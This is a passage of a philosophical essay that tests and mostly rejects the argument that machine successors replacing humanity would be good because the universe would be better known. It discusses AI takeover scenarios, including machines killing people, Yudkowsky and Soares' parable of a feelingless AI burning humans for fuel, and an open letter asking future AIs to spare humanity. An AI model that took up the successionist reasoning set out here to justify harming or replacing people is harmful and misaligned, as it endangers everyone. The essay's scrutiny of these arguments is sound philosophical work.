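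Frick denies that preventing potential people from being born is what makes extinction wrong. In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek object to his argument and to a similar one by Elizabeth Finneron-Burns. Both arguments assume that people can't be harmed by never existing. If Beard and Kaczmarek are right, we may have to count the unborn as well as humanity's own value. That would make the case for preserving humanity much stronger, although a successionist could then try to count unborn machines in favor of replacing it.

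Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, go further than Frick and hold that humans collectively have "absolute intrinsic value", so their disappearance would be a loss for the universe. They draw on the philosopher Guy Kahane's argument that if nothing beyond the Earth has value and, as most people assume, humans matter far more than other animals, then humanity has more cosmic significance than anything else.

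However, Kahane's argument concerns our *share* of the universe's value, not how much value we have. A single candle in a dark hall gives all the light there, but it is no brighter than it would be among a thousand others. So being alone doesn't make humanity's value too great to exchange. Likewise, if successors knew a thousand times as much as we do, our share would shrink but we would be worth no less.

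Lavazza and Vilaça want humanity to have successors, but only as a precaution. If a slow disaster such as climate change were about to wipe us out, they would like humanlike robots to carry on what was best in us. These successors should be able to feel or to reason, but even unconscious ones might preserve human knowledge as a gift for any aliens who visited. Lavazza and Vilaça therefore value the knowledge without treating it as a reason for anyone to die.

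They also report a warning from the philosopher Timothy Murphy to people who defend human survival by pointing to the benefits of human life. If those benefits are why we should continue, we may have to give way to descendants whose lives contain greater ones, even if those descendants are no longer human. This is a problem for anyone who values humanity only for what it produces, whether happiness or knowledge. Frick can avoid it because he values humanity itself.

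If Lenman is right that the timing of extinction doesn't matter impersonally, the defender has less to outweigh. He compares our wish for people to come after us with a couple's wish for a child. That wish is reasonable, but the couple should give it up if they know that the child would have a life of agony.

His view is just as much a problem for the knowledge gained in the exchange. A novel isn't better simply for being longer. If more centuries of human history wouldn't make the universe any better, it is hard to see why more volumes of physics would. The defender might answer that each new volume contains something no one knew before, whereas each new century only repeats the last. But centuries also bring new things, as the twentieth brought jazz.

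## Would the universe be better known without us?

Even if the defender of the self-knowledge argument is right about every question of value, and a better-known universe is worth almost any sacrifice, she still needs premise 4. If humanity's end would leave the universe no better known, people would die for nothing even by her own standard.

### Four futures

The future might contain only humans, only their successors, both, or neither. The last is plainly the worst for knowledge, because books and telescopes would remain for a while but nobody would learn anything from them.

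To justify getting rid of humans, the defender has to compare successors alone with successors and humans together. Successors alone do seem much better than humans alone, because machines could think for a billion years and humans are short-lived, but that is only a reason to create successors.

Let S be what successors would learn by themselves, h what humans would add that successors would never have found out without them, and r what successors would fail to learn because humans used up resources or got in the way. Together, humans and successors would learn S − r + h, so removing humans adds knowledge only if r is greater than h. Because S is the same in both futures, the fact that successors might learn a million times what we know is not by itself a reason for human extinction.

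Both r and h could be small. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts of power, and the Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much. Forests and farms need far more than humanity's 20 trillion watts, but still only a tiny fraction of the Sun's light. The defender can say that h is small because good enough machines would soon discover anything a human could, and she may be right. But nobody can measure either quantity yet, so she can't assume that r is larger.

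People could also hinder the machines more seriously than by using up energy. They might ban the machines' research, switch the machines off, or start a nuclear war that destroys them. If people held successors back for ever, r would be almost as large as S, and premise 4 would probably be true. But there is usually a less drastic remedy than extinction. When street lamps spoil an observatory's view, astronomers ask the town to shade the lamps, or they build the next telescope in a desert. Similarly, machines strong enough to kill eight billion people could probably move to the asteroid belt instead.

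Keeping both humans and their machine successors also makes it less likely that no one will be left to study the universe. If the successors had a one-in-ten chance of dying out and humans had a one-in-five chance, and the two risks were independent, the chance of both dying out would be one in fifty. Real risks are not fully independent, since a war between the two could destroy both. But machines would survive a pandemic, and many software faults would not kill people.

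### The cost of waiting

The defender may feel that all this caution wastes time, because stars are burning out with nobody there to study them. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated a similar loss in potential lives. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around each one, humanity loses the chance of more than ten trillion lives for every second it delays settling the supercluster. If computers can run conscious minds, the figure rises to about 10²⁹ lives a second.

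This looks like an argument for hurrying, but Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas our choices could realistically delay settlement by only years or decades, so whether anyone gets there matters much more than when. He reckoned that a utilitarian should accept a delay of over ten million years in return for cutting the risk of failure by one percentage point. (Strictly, "astronomical waste" means the cost of delay, though a reference entry also called *Astronomical waste* observes that many writers use the phrase for the cost of failing altogether.)

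The same arithmetic applies to knowledge. Let T be the time left for inquiry and d the length of a delay. Let p be the chance that a hurried replacement fails for good, and q the chance that a delayed one does. If knowledge grows steadily, hurrying gives an expected (1 − p)T years of inquiry, and waiting gives (1 − q)(T − d). Waiting is better whenever p − q is greater than d/T. If T is a billion years and d is a thousand, d/T is one in a million. If those thousand years of careful work lowered the chance of failure from 10 to 9 per cent, they would on average add about ten million years of inquiry and lose about a thousand.

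Knowledge may not grow steadily, however. If it doubled every thousand years right up to the end, a thousand-year delay would halve the final total, but physics doesn't allow that much doubling. Starting from a single bit, 333 doublings would take the total past 10¹⁰⁰ bits. Converting the Sun's whole mass to energy would not provide enough to erase that many bits, even at the temperature of the cosmic horizon. A galaxy of a hundred billion suns would allow only about 37 more doublings. So growth would have to slow within the first half a million years or so, and a late start would then make little difference to the total. The expansion of the universe carries some galaxies out of reach while we wait, but so slowly, over billions of years, that successors would lose only a tiny share of them in a thousand years.

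Bostrom's paper gives a reason not to replace humans hastily, but it doesn't show that humans must survive. He defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out "Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently cripple its potential, and such life would include a thriving machine civilisation. He also considered people who think we owe something only to those who exist now or will exist anyway. They have more reason to want fast progress, since people alive today must live long enough to benefit from it. A defender of extinction can't use that reason, because it depends on saving people she is prepared to lose.

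Another reason to wait is that humans who carry on alone this century can still build successors in the next, whereas successors who had wiped out humanity might never be able to bring it back. The essay *Unpicking Extinction* argues on these grounds for delaying extinction by default, though it also says that extinction is less obviously bad than most people assume. The successors themselves could reason the same way. Chakrabarti (2025) revised an open letter, originally by James Miller and colleagues, that asks future AI systems to spare humanity and the ecosystems it depends on. The letter argues that a machine able to turn whole planets into computers should expect to learn much more than it knows now, and might regret destroying something it could have kept. Bringing the biosphere back would probably take more resources than leaving it alone, and the revived humans would be less inclined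 to trust whoever had killed them.

### What would vanish with us

Some of what humans know is hard to pass on. In 1982 the Australian philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who has learned every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. When she walks out and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn something new: what it is like to see red. Critics reply that she gains only an ability, such as imagining red, and Jackson later gave up his conclusion that physics leaves out some facts. But even if the critics are right, Mary got something from the tomato that she hadn't got from her textbooks. In *EP 332 Worldviews*, the podcaster Jim Rutt says something similar about wandering through an old hardwood forest, which he thinks people have to experience because they can't yet explain it. If our successors never tasted or felt anything,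 this kind of knowledge would disappear with the last creature that had it.

People also speak about 7,000 languages, many of which have few written records. In Tuyuca, a language of the north-western Amazon, verb endings show how the speaker knows what she is saying, for example whether she saw it happen, worked it out from traces or heard it from someone else. A successor with a good grammar book would know that rule, but it might not know how speakers bend it for a joke unless somebody had written that down.

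Practical skill is another case. A violin maker taps a thin plate of spruce and can hear whether it needs more planing. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle called this knowing *how*, as opposed to knowing *that* something is so. Some philosophers now argue that knowing how is knowledge of facts, but violin makers would still struggle to state those facts, and they mostly learn them by working alongside another maker.

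Other species hold information that humans have not finished studying. Biologists have named about two million species, and a common estimate puts the total, excluding bacteria and similar microbes, at nearly nine million. Humans are destroying some of this information by clearing forests and driving species extinct before anyone has described them. That damage belongs in r and is a fair point for the defender, but it doesn't help her if the successors would clear the remaining forests too.

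The obvious reply is that successors could copy everything first. Nine million genomes, at about a gigabyte each, would fit in a single large data centre. Successors could also interview every speaker of every language and film every violin maker at work, and would probably do so more thoroughly than humans ever have.

But a recorder captures only what it was designed to look for. Until the 1970s, biologists took some methane-producing microbes for ordinary bacteria because they look like bacteria under a microscope. In 1977, Carl Woese and George Fox compared a molecule found in all living cells and discovered that these microbes belong to a separate branch of life, now called the archaea. Anyone who had photographed every microbe in 1970 and then sterilised the Earth would have lost one of the main facts about the history of life. A complete set of genomes would have preserved that fact,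 but not what whales learn from their mothers.

Perhaps successors could simulate whatever they had failed to record. But a simulation is only as good as the information that goes into it, and the usual way to find its mistakes is to compare it with the original. A simulation of human experience accurate enough to contain what Mary felt would also, arguably, contain Mary. If it did, the successors would be keeping human beings alive in a new form, and if it didn't, they would still be missing what she knew.

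Chakrabarti's letter adds that humans are a real example of an advanced species produced by evolution, which could be useful to machines that later met another such species. That would be a small contribution to h and would matter only if there is another to meet.

### Does a successor know anything?

So far S has stood for what successors would learn, which assumes that they would learn something. A rain gauge records information about the weather, but few people would say it knows that it rained on Tuesday. Knowing something is usually taken to require at least a true belief that isn't a lucky guess. Understanding takes more. A schoolboy can know that E = mc² because his teacher told him, whereas a physicist can explain why it holds and what would follow if it didn't. Consciousness is different again, since a baby can feel a stomach ache without understanding what causes it.

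Even people can use visual information without the experience of seeing. Some patients with damage to the visual part of the brain say they see nothing in one area of their vision. When a researcher asks them to guess where a light in that area is, they point to it far more accurately than they would by chance. It's debatable whether they know where the light is.

In 1980 the American philosopher John Searle argued that processing information is never enough for understanding. He imagined himself in a room, following an English rulebook for matching Chinese symbols with others. People outside would think the room contained a Chinese speaker, but he wouldn't understand a word. Many critics answered that Searle is only one part of a system that includes the rulebook, and that the whole system might understand Chinese. As with the library and its staff, much depends on how the parts work together.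 If the critics are right, a machine that could explain a result and apply it to new cases might understand it without feeling anything.

Mathematics has recently provided some evidence. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released AI-written papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 per cent of the 372 were fully solved and that 42 per cent came with a complete computer-checked proof. According to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal models, solved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem, on 20 November. Humans were present throughout and contributed a great deal. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognised a favourite trick of his own in two of OpenAI's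 "deeply creative" solutions. But the day after the release, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human. A few weeks earlier, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medallists had accepted that AI can solve major problems, but argued that solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, understanding.

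These results show that machines can make discoveries very quickly while humans are still here. They don't show what machines would achieve alone, and later systems may need less from us. The medallists were concerned with human understanding and how mathematicians pass it on, and they didn't show that machines can't understand their own proofs.

People also disagree about the goal. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, says that some mathematicians care most about solving problems and treat understanding as a means to that, while others do the reverse. Timothy Nguyen, in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but adds that anyone who also values finding out what is true, whether or not we understand it, should welcome machine-made truths.

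A defender can't just count truths, though, because most of them, like Hurka's blades of grass, are worth very little. Tao (2026) points out that anyone can produce endless open problems, such as finding a very distant digit of pi, and that the answers to nearly all of them would teach us nothing. So S has to measure understanding, or something close to it, which makes it much harder to be sure in advance that S will be large.

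The defender must also decide whether understanding counts if nobody is conscious of it. *Unpicking Extinction* recalls Bostrom's "uninhabited society", from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which has advanced technology but nobody who is conscious or whose welfare matters. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe a similar future in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, on the website of their book about superintelligence. In their parable, a machine with no feelings burns every human for fuel and fills galaxy after galaxy with intricate puppet shows, with nobody else left to watch them.

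Supporters of effective accelerationism, quoted in *Unpicking Extinction*, answer that nobody need worry about "zombie" intelligence because it would be at a thermodynamic and evolutionary disadvantage, so conscious minds would beat it. Consciousness evolved in animals, which may mean that it was useful to them. But chess programs beat every human player, and hardly anyone thinks they are conscious, so winning doesn't always require consciousness. If the supporters are wrong, the mistake would become clear only after the zombies had won, when no conscious being would be left to notice it.

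Yudkowsky and Soares want humanity to build superintelligence one day, and they reject the idea that people must choose between racing ahead and keeping the universe for humans for ever. They propose stopping for now and working towards a future in which humans or their descendants live alongside new kinds of mind. This is the third of the four futures, and someone who cares about knowledge has good reason to prefer it.

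### If we are the only ones

If knowledge is as valuable as the defender thinks, Knutzen's unfinished science is one reason for humanity to continue. Another is that there may be no other knowers. Trotta (2022), in *The Future of Life on Earth*, calls the Earth the only known place that harbours intelligent life. If there is no other such place, a disaster here could end cosmic self-knowledge. Even if some machines already know things, they would soon stop if everyone died tomorrow, because people still run the power stations and repair the chip factories.

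Rutt concludes that, until we learn otherwise, we should assume that we are the only general intelligence in the universe, and he regards protecting its future as a sacred obligation. He wants to protect other species partly for the same reason. His favourite candidate to replace us is the raccoon, which he thinks might develop general intelligence in another 30 or 40 million years.

Even people who look forward to machine minds argue this way. Wiley (2018), in *Mind Uploading and the Question of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, expects most intelligent species to develop mind uploading and AI before interstellar travel. Like Lovelock, he takes the absence of any sign of such species as evidence that we are almost alone in the galaxy. He infers that humanity is responsible for whatever consciousness and purpose the galaxy has, and that avoiding extinction is even more important than people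 realise. An essay in Nautilus likewise argues for reducing the risk of global catastrophe because humanity could be the universe's only chance to become something better.

We don't know whether we are alone. Common Dreams (2021) reports that the writer Holden Karnofsky uses a 2018 Oxford paper to argue that intelligent life is probably extremely rare, but others expect plenty of it. Kahane, whose abstract appears in Secular Frontier's *Kahane on Cosmic Insignificance*, says only that humanity might have immense cosmic significance and that we can't yet tell.

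The defender's position is awkward whether knowers are rare or common in the universe. If they are rare, replacing the only ones we are sure of is a terrible gamble. If they are common, losing humanity would do less harm to the universe's self-knowledge, but a successor would also add less to it, because others have probably made most of the same discoveries already. Extinction would then destroy eight billion people, and everything only they knew, in exchange for little new knowledge.

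This argument protects humans only while the universe's self-knowledge depends on them. If successors spread to many stars, clearly understood what they found there and needed nothing from Earth, losing humanity would no longer put the whole inquiry at risk. A few thousand people might then be enough as a precaution, or none might be needed.

The philosopher Todd May values human inquiry but does not treat it as what justifies people's lives. In Gulf News' *Would human extinction be a tragedy?*, he says that extinction would end our sense of wonder, our art and the sciences that try to understand the universe, and that this would be a loss to the world even if nobody were left to feel it. He still suspects that the world might be better off without us because of what we do to animals. However, he distinguishes having no future humans from asking living people to die. He asks how many human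 lives it would be worth sacrificing to save the works of Shakespeare, and answers that even one innocent life would be too many.

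## Who may decide, and from whose point of view?

Todd May refuses the trade because of what it would do to one innocent person. Some supporters of replacement say they take a wider view. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), a researcher from a major AI company said at drinks after the "Worthy Successor" symposium that he was okay with human extinction "on the cosmic level". His position assumes there is a cosmic level to judge from. Even if there is, he would still need some authority over the people who would die.

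### What Sidgwick meant

Sutton asked his listeners to take "the point of view of the universe". The phrase goes back to Henry Sidgwick, whose *The Methods of Ethics* first appeared in 1874. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick* (2004) describes the book as in many ways the culmination of classical utilitarianism, the view that people should aim at the greatest happiness of the greatest number. *Science and Speciesism* quotes Sidgwick's claim that one individual's good matters no more than another's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe".

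Sidgwick was making a claim about fairness, and the words in brackets suggest he knew the universe doesn't literally have a point of view. Suppose you and a stranger both have toothache, hers is worse, and there is one painkiller. You naturally care more about your own tooth, but you can also see that a pain isn't worse just because it is yours. Sidgwick's phrase describes what you see when you set aside which of the two people you are.

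When Sidgwick took the universe's point of view, he compared individuals with one another. He didn't treat the universe as another moral patient with a good of its own. On his view, each of the eight billion people alive counts as much as any other. Sutton also takes the universe's point of view, but he looks at stars, planets, life and machines on a scale too large to make out individual people.

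Sidgwick's view still doesn't rule out replacing humanity. He wrote that it seems "arbitrary and unreasonable" to leave out the pleasure of any sentient being (Sidgwick, 1907). If our successors could feel pleasure, theirs would count too, and there might be enough of it to outweigh ours. But he thought happiness was the only ultimate good. His reasoning might therefore justify replacing humanity with happier beings, but never with beings that merely knew more or that felt nothing.

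### Williams and the missing test

In *The Human Prejudice*, a lecture published in 2006 after his death, the English philosopher Bernard Williams denied that there is any cosmic point of view. When people believed that God was watching them, it made sense to ask how important they were in the scheme of things. Many have since stopped believing in God but still worry about their importance, and they conclude from the size of the galaxy that human beings hardly matter. Williams thought this was a muddle, because there is no test of cosmic importance for human activities to fail.

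Williams praised Nietzsche for getting this right in a short fable. In it, clever creatures on a planet circling some star invented knowledge. Eventually the creatures and their star were gone, and it made no difference to anything else. A defender of the self-knowledge argument might find this unbearable and want to build something that would keep the knowledge going. Williams thought there is nobody out there to be disappointed by its loss. He held that human life matters a great deal from our own point of view, which is the only one we need.

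He applied the same reasoning to the claim that it is "simply better" for culture and intelligence to flourish. Insects have diversified far more than people have, so a judge with no stake might well prefer insects. When we rank intelligence above variety, we are expressing what we care about. A successionist who ranks intelligence above everything else is also expressing what he cares about, even if he says he speaks for the universe.

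Williams also criticised a more modest device, the ideal observer, an imaginary being who knows everything and cares equally about all suffering. He argued that feeling every pain in the world at once, even for a few seconds, would be a nightmare, and that anyone who acted on it would destroy the planet to make it stop. We could just as easily imagine an observer who cares only about how much understanding there is, and who would presumably want the forests turned into telescopes. Both observers want whatever we decided they should want when we imagined them.

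This is a good reply to the researcher on the hotel balcony, but it doesn't refute premise 2. Moore and Ross thought some things were good, period, whether or not the universe approved of them. Sigal Samuel, writing in Vox, agrees with Korsgaard that value is always value *to someone*, but Ross's comparison of two universes gives some evidence against that. So Williams shows that appealing to the cosmos adds nothing to the claim that knowledge is good, but whether the claim is true without that appeal is still an open question.

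### The charge of speciesism

Anyone who says that humans matter because they are "us" may be accused of speciesism, as Page is said to have accused Musk. The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word, and the Australian philosopher Peter Singer made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). Singer defined it as "a prejudice or attitude of bias in favour of the interests of" one's own species and against those of others.

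He makes a strong argument that pain shouldn't count for less because of the species of whoever feels it. Pain is bad for whoever feels it. We think a racist is wrong to give less weight to someone's pain because of the person's race, since race has nothing to do with how much it hurts, and neither does species. Defenders of humanity usually point to reason or language instead, but a newborn baby has neither, and some animals reason better than she does. If we protect the baby anyway, our protection can't depend on reason or language.

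By the same argument, a machine successor that could suffer or enjoy its life would have interests that count, and being made of silicon would be no reason to ignore them.

But as with Sutton's AI citizens, this is a reason to share the Earth with such machines, not to remove the people who already live here. Someone who thought humans could be killed *because* they are only biological would have the same prejudice, but against humans.

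Singer's account of killing is more protective than his critics sometimes suggest. In *Practical Ethics* (1979), he argued that beings who are aware of themselves as living over time are individuals with lives of their own, not containers for happiness that we may empty and refill. Most humans are aware of themselves in this way. As a utilitarian, Singer can't say that killing them is always wrong, but their being speciesists would not justify it.

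Williams rejected the comparison between favouring human beings and racism. When racists were challenged to justify themselves, they made false claims about other people's intelligence or morals. People who favour human beings mostly make no further claims. If we hear that humans are trapped in a burning building, we send the fire brigade without asking how clever the trapped people are. Williams admitted that this doesn't rule out prejudice, but he thought our preference was better understood as loyalty, like loyalty to a threatened culture.

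Williams imagined benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens who arrive on Earth, study our history, and conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until we are gone. People who have trained themselves to distrust any preference for humans might feel obliged to agree, because they couldn't be sure that their reluctance to die was more than bias. Williams thought the only question left at that point was "Which side are you on?"

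Singer replied that people ask this question in wars and ethnic conflicts to make any doubt look like treason. Grau's *A Sensible Speciesism?*, which defends Williams, reports the philosopher Julian Savulescu's objections that Williams underestimated how similar speciesism is to racism and sexism, ignored how arbitrary species membership is, and relied on a disputed theory about what it takes to have a reason.

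The complaint about arbitrariness seems to me hardest to answer if humans can appeal only to loyalty, because machines could be loyal too. If "they're one of us" is a good enough reason for people to defend people, it is a good enough reason for machines to side with machines, and the two sides can only fight. Williams saw part of this problem. He wrote that the only question about animals is how we should treat them, since they can't argue with us, but that it would be a serious mistake to think of intelligent aliens that way. He suggested that if we couldn't share a life with them, we might agree on a non-aggression pact.

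A pact needs terms that both sides can accept. Humans and machines might both accept "nobody may kill those who are unwilling to die", but not "humans come first". The first rule protects machines from people as well as people from machines, and a person can rely on it without claiming that her species is special.

### Using people, and clearing them away

Immanuel Kant gave the best-known defence of such a principle. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he wrote that we must always treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, as an end and never merely as a means. By "humanity" he meant the capacity to set ends and act on reasons, so the principle would also protect a successor that had this capacity. You use a taxi driver as a means of getting home, but not *merely* as a means, because he has agreed to drive you. If you forced him to drive at gunpoint, you would be using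 him merely as a means, because he would no longer be pursuing any purpose of his own.

In the self-knowledge argument, people are usually obstacles (premise 4) rather than raw material. A machine that broke people down for their atoms would be using them merely as means. But if I push a man off a narrow bridge so that I can cross it, I haven't used him for anything, because his being there didn't help me. Kant's ban on using people merely as means therefore doesn't strictly cover the case, but the other half of his principle, that we must treat people as ends, does. I have treated the man as an obstacle even though his purposes matter as much as mine.

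Kant also distinguished price from dignity. Anything with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, while a person has dignity and has no equivalent. If he was right, the exchange rate between knowledge and lives that was hard to find earlier doesn't exist. Many people find this too strict, since governments have to decide how much to spend on crash barriers. But deciding how much to spend on saving people is different from deciding what price would justify killing them.

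Section 86 of Kant's *Critique of Judgment* (1790) also bears directly on premise 2. Kant considered and rejected the idea that the world gets its value from having somebody in it to contemplate it. He argued that if the observer saw only things without any final purpose, their being known couldn't give them any value. Kant thought that value in the world depends on beings with a good will, which even a perfect astronomer might lack.

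### Who could complain?

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a similar result from contractualism, the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Each person can object only on her own behalf, so a million people with mild headaches can't combine their complaints to outweigh one person's death.

Finneron-Burns examines four reasons for thinking extinction wrong:

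1. Millions of people would never be born.
2. Rational life and civilisation would be lost.
3. Existing people would suffer pain or death.
4. They would suffer various psychological traumas.

She argues that a contractualist can admit only the last two. People who never exist have no standpoint from which to object, and civilisation isn't a person. (Beard and Kaczmarek, as we saw, dispute what she says about the unborn.)

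This excludes the loss of humanity's whole future, which seems to help the defender of extinction, but it also excludes the benefits she appeals to. Knowledge isn't a person, so it can't object to being left undiscovered, and successors that nobody has built can't object to never being built. Eight billion living people do have the strongest possible objection to a principle that would let someone kill them, and nobody has an objection to leaving them alone.

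Scanlon thought that what we owe to one another is only part of morality. He allowed that impersonal values can give us reasons, so a contractualist can still care about knowledge, or about forests. But she can't claim that the value of knowledge makes the killing fair to the people killed.

### The floor and the dancers

Hegel thought that the suffering of history's victims makes sense when history is seen as a whole. In his lectures on the philosophy of history, he called history a "slaughter-bench" on which the happiness of peoples and the virtue of individuals have been sacrificed, and asked what final purpose the sacrifices served. He answered that the purpose was for spirit to come to know itself as free. Few famous philosophers have come closer to justifying human deaths by a kind of cosmic self-knowledge, and two nineteenth-century Russians hated his argument.

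Hegel, however, meant his account to reconcile people to what had already happened. He called it a theodicy, a justification of God in the face of evil, and he did not tell anyone in the lectures to add to the slaughter. He also said that each individual's moral and religious life is an end in itself and not merely a means.

Alexander Herzen, who had admired Hegel, wrote the opening dialogue of *From the Other Shore* at the end of 1847. In it he asked whether we really want to condemn those alive today to be caryatids, stone women holding up a floor on which others will one day dance. He added that an infinitely distant goal is a trap rather than a goal, and he thought that each generation is its own purpose.

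Tipler's Omega Point is a nearly pure example of Herzen's trap, because life approaches it for ever and never reaches it. People sacrificed for the universe's self-knowledge would also be worse off than Herzen's workers. Those workers could at least imagine their great-grandchildren enjoying the result, whereas human extinction would leave no descendants to enjoy it.

In Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880), Ivan tells his brother Alyosha about a girl of five whose parents locked her in a freezing outhouse all night. People say that without such things human beings could never have learned the difference between good and evil. Ivan answers that "the whole world of knowledge is not worth that child's prayer". He doesn't want even a final harmony so perfect that the victims themselves forgive what was done to them, if it requires such suffering, and he "respectfully" returns his ticket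 to it.

Then he asks Alyosha two questions. Would he agree to build a world that made everyone happy in the end if he had to torture one small child to death to do it? And could he believe that the people he was building it for would accept happiness on those terms? Alyosha says no to both. The second question is worth asking about successors. If they were as wise as their admirers hope, they might be appalled to learn what had been done for them. If they weren't appalled, we would have some reason to doubt their wisdom.

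Ivan's examples all involve terrible suffering, so his protest has less force against a painless end. Herzen's still applies, because people who die painlessly would still be used to support a future they won't share in.

### The consequentialist's reply

Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, have a serious answer to all this, which is that refusing to act has victims too. Suppose a million other children will freeze in outhouses if Alyosha declines to build his world. By refusing, he avoids harming one child himself but leaves a million to suffer. We already accept some deaths for the sake of large benefits. Engineers planning a long tunnel can estimate how many workers will die digging it, and we build it anyway. Many philosophers who believe in rights also think that we may override them when enough is at stake, for example by killing an innocent person to save a million.

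These examples give little support to the self-knowledge argument. The workers in the tunnel chose the job, each faced a small risk, and the foreman was trying to keep them alive. The innocent person dies to save a million others. Nobody's life depends on whether the universe is better understood. Killing a man to stop a flood is very different from killing him to improve everybody's grasp of algebra, however many people would benefit and however much they would enjoy it.

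A determined consequentialist will deny that this difference matters. She will say that successors who never get to exist lose everything, just as the people in the flood would. Her position is consistent, but it depends on the heavily disputed claim that beings who never exist can be victims. If she accepts that claim, she must also count all the humans who will never exist.

In the standard examples, consequentialists can justify a few deaths by pointing to the many lives saved. That argument is harder to make for human extinction, because everybody dies and the beneficiaries are hypothetical.

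### Dying out by choice

Suppose that nobody is killed, but people have fewer children each generation until the last of them die naturally, with machines to care for them and continue the research. If every couple had one child on average, each generation would be half the size of the one before, and eight billion people would fall to one in about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years. That is a negligible delay on a scale of billions of years, so a defender of extinction who prefers killing to waiting needs to explain why.

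Most of the objections seem to disappear. Nobody uses these people or pushes them aside. If they all really want this and none of them suffers from it, nobody has a complaint that Finneron-Burns would recognise. They are no longer Herzen's caryatids, holding up a floor for others to dance on. Les Knight, who started the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement in 1991, asks for no more than this, though he wants it for the sake of other species.

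Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children the "greatest of conceivable crimes" from a utilitarian point of view, because it would prevent so much happiness. But no woman has a duty to have a baby so that the species can continue, and if each woman is within her rights to refuse, it is hard to see how all of them together could commit a crime. One can think the outcome a great loss, as Frick would, and also think that nobody is entitled to prevent it by force.

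Voluntary extinction would need unanimous agreement thirty times over, though, and someone will want children. If one person in a thousand held out, those eight million people would be more than enough to start again, and they would bring up their children to value having children. Anyone who tried to guarantee extinction would have to stop the dissenters. China's one-child policy, which aimed at far less than extinction, led officials to force women to have abortions and sterilisations.

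Children are a further difficulty, since a baby born into the last generation has not agreed to extinction. She might reasonably resent growing old in a world with no young people. Her parents could reply that their only alternative was not to have her, and that her life is still worth living. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether that reply is good enough.

So people may let humanity end in this way if they all choose to, and the self-knowledge argument could be one of their reasons, but it can't justify making that choice for others. Another advantage of a gradual decline is that any generation can change its mind, until the last one is too old to have children.

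### A hundred well-meaning people

Someone who believes that replacement would be good, and that most people would never agree to it, might act in secret. Sidgwick thought it could sometimes be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to recommend openly. Williams (2009), in *The point of view of the universe*, attributed this view to a flaw in Sidgwick's standpoint, which separates the theory that justifies our actions from the attachments that make us who we are. There is also a statistical reason to distrust a person who acts in secret, even if their motives are perfect.

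*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) considers a group of people who can each take an action that would affect everybody. All of them care only about the common good, and each acts on her own judgement. The action will then happen more often than it should, because only one of them has to go ahead, and that person will tend to be the one who has overestimated the benefits most.

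Suppose that replacing humanity would be a mistake, and that each of a hundred laboratories could do it. Each studies the question carefully and has only a 1 per cent chance of getting the answer wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all hundred get it right is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. The chance that at least one of them ends humanity by mistake is about 63 per cent. If five laboratories had to agree before any could act, that chance would fall to about 0.3 per cent.

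Real errors are not independent, because people in the same small circle read the same essays and socialise together. If the laboratories all reasoned in the same way, the chance of a disaster would be only 1 per cent, but requiring five of them to agree would not reduce it, because they would all make the same mistake. Requiring agreement therefore helps only if the people who must agree think differently.

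Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares the problem to an auction. The winner may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. Similarly, if you alone are convinced that humanity should go extinct, and thousands of equally thoughtful people have considered the same arguments and disagree, their disagreement is evidence that you have misjudged them.

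The published version of the paper, *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), proposes a principle that would discourage people from acting alone in such cases. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that society owes a lot to people who ignored the majority, and notes that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history doesn't clearly support them. This is a fair objection to conformity as a general rule. A printer who publishes a banned book against everyone's advice may turn out to be right, and if he is wrong, people can stop reading it. But if human extinction were a mistake, nobody would be left to discover or correct it.

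Vetoes have a similar problem. If replacement were good and any one of a hundred groups could block it, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one blocked it by mistake, but the groups could discuss it again the following year.

### What people say when someone asks them

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked members of the public to rank a version of Parfit's three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everybody. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those people whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. People who choose the latter think extinction is uniquely bad, beyond the number of deaths.

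The researchers questioned 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States, giving different groups different versions of the question. In one version, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile but killed nobody. A third reminded people to consider the long-term consequences, and a fourth told them that survivors would go on to a long and wonderful future.

| Version of the question | UK: extinction uniquely bad | US: extinction uniquely bad |
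|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% |
| People die, with a wonderful future at stake | 77% | 67% |

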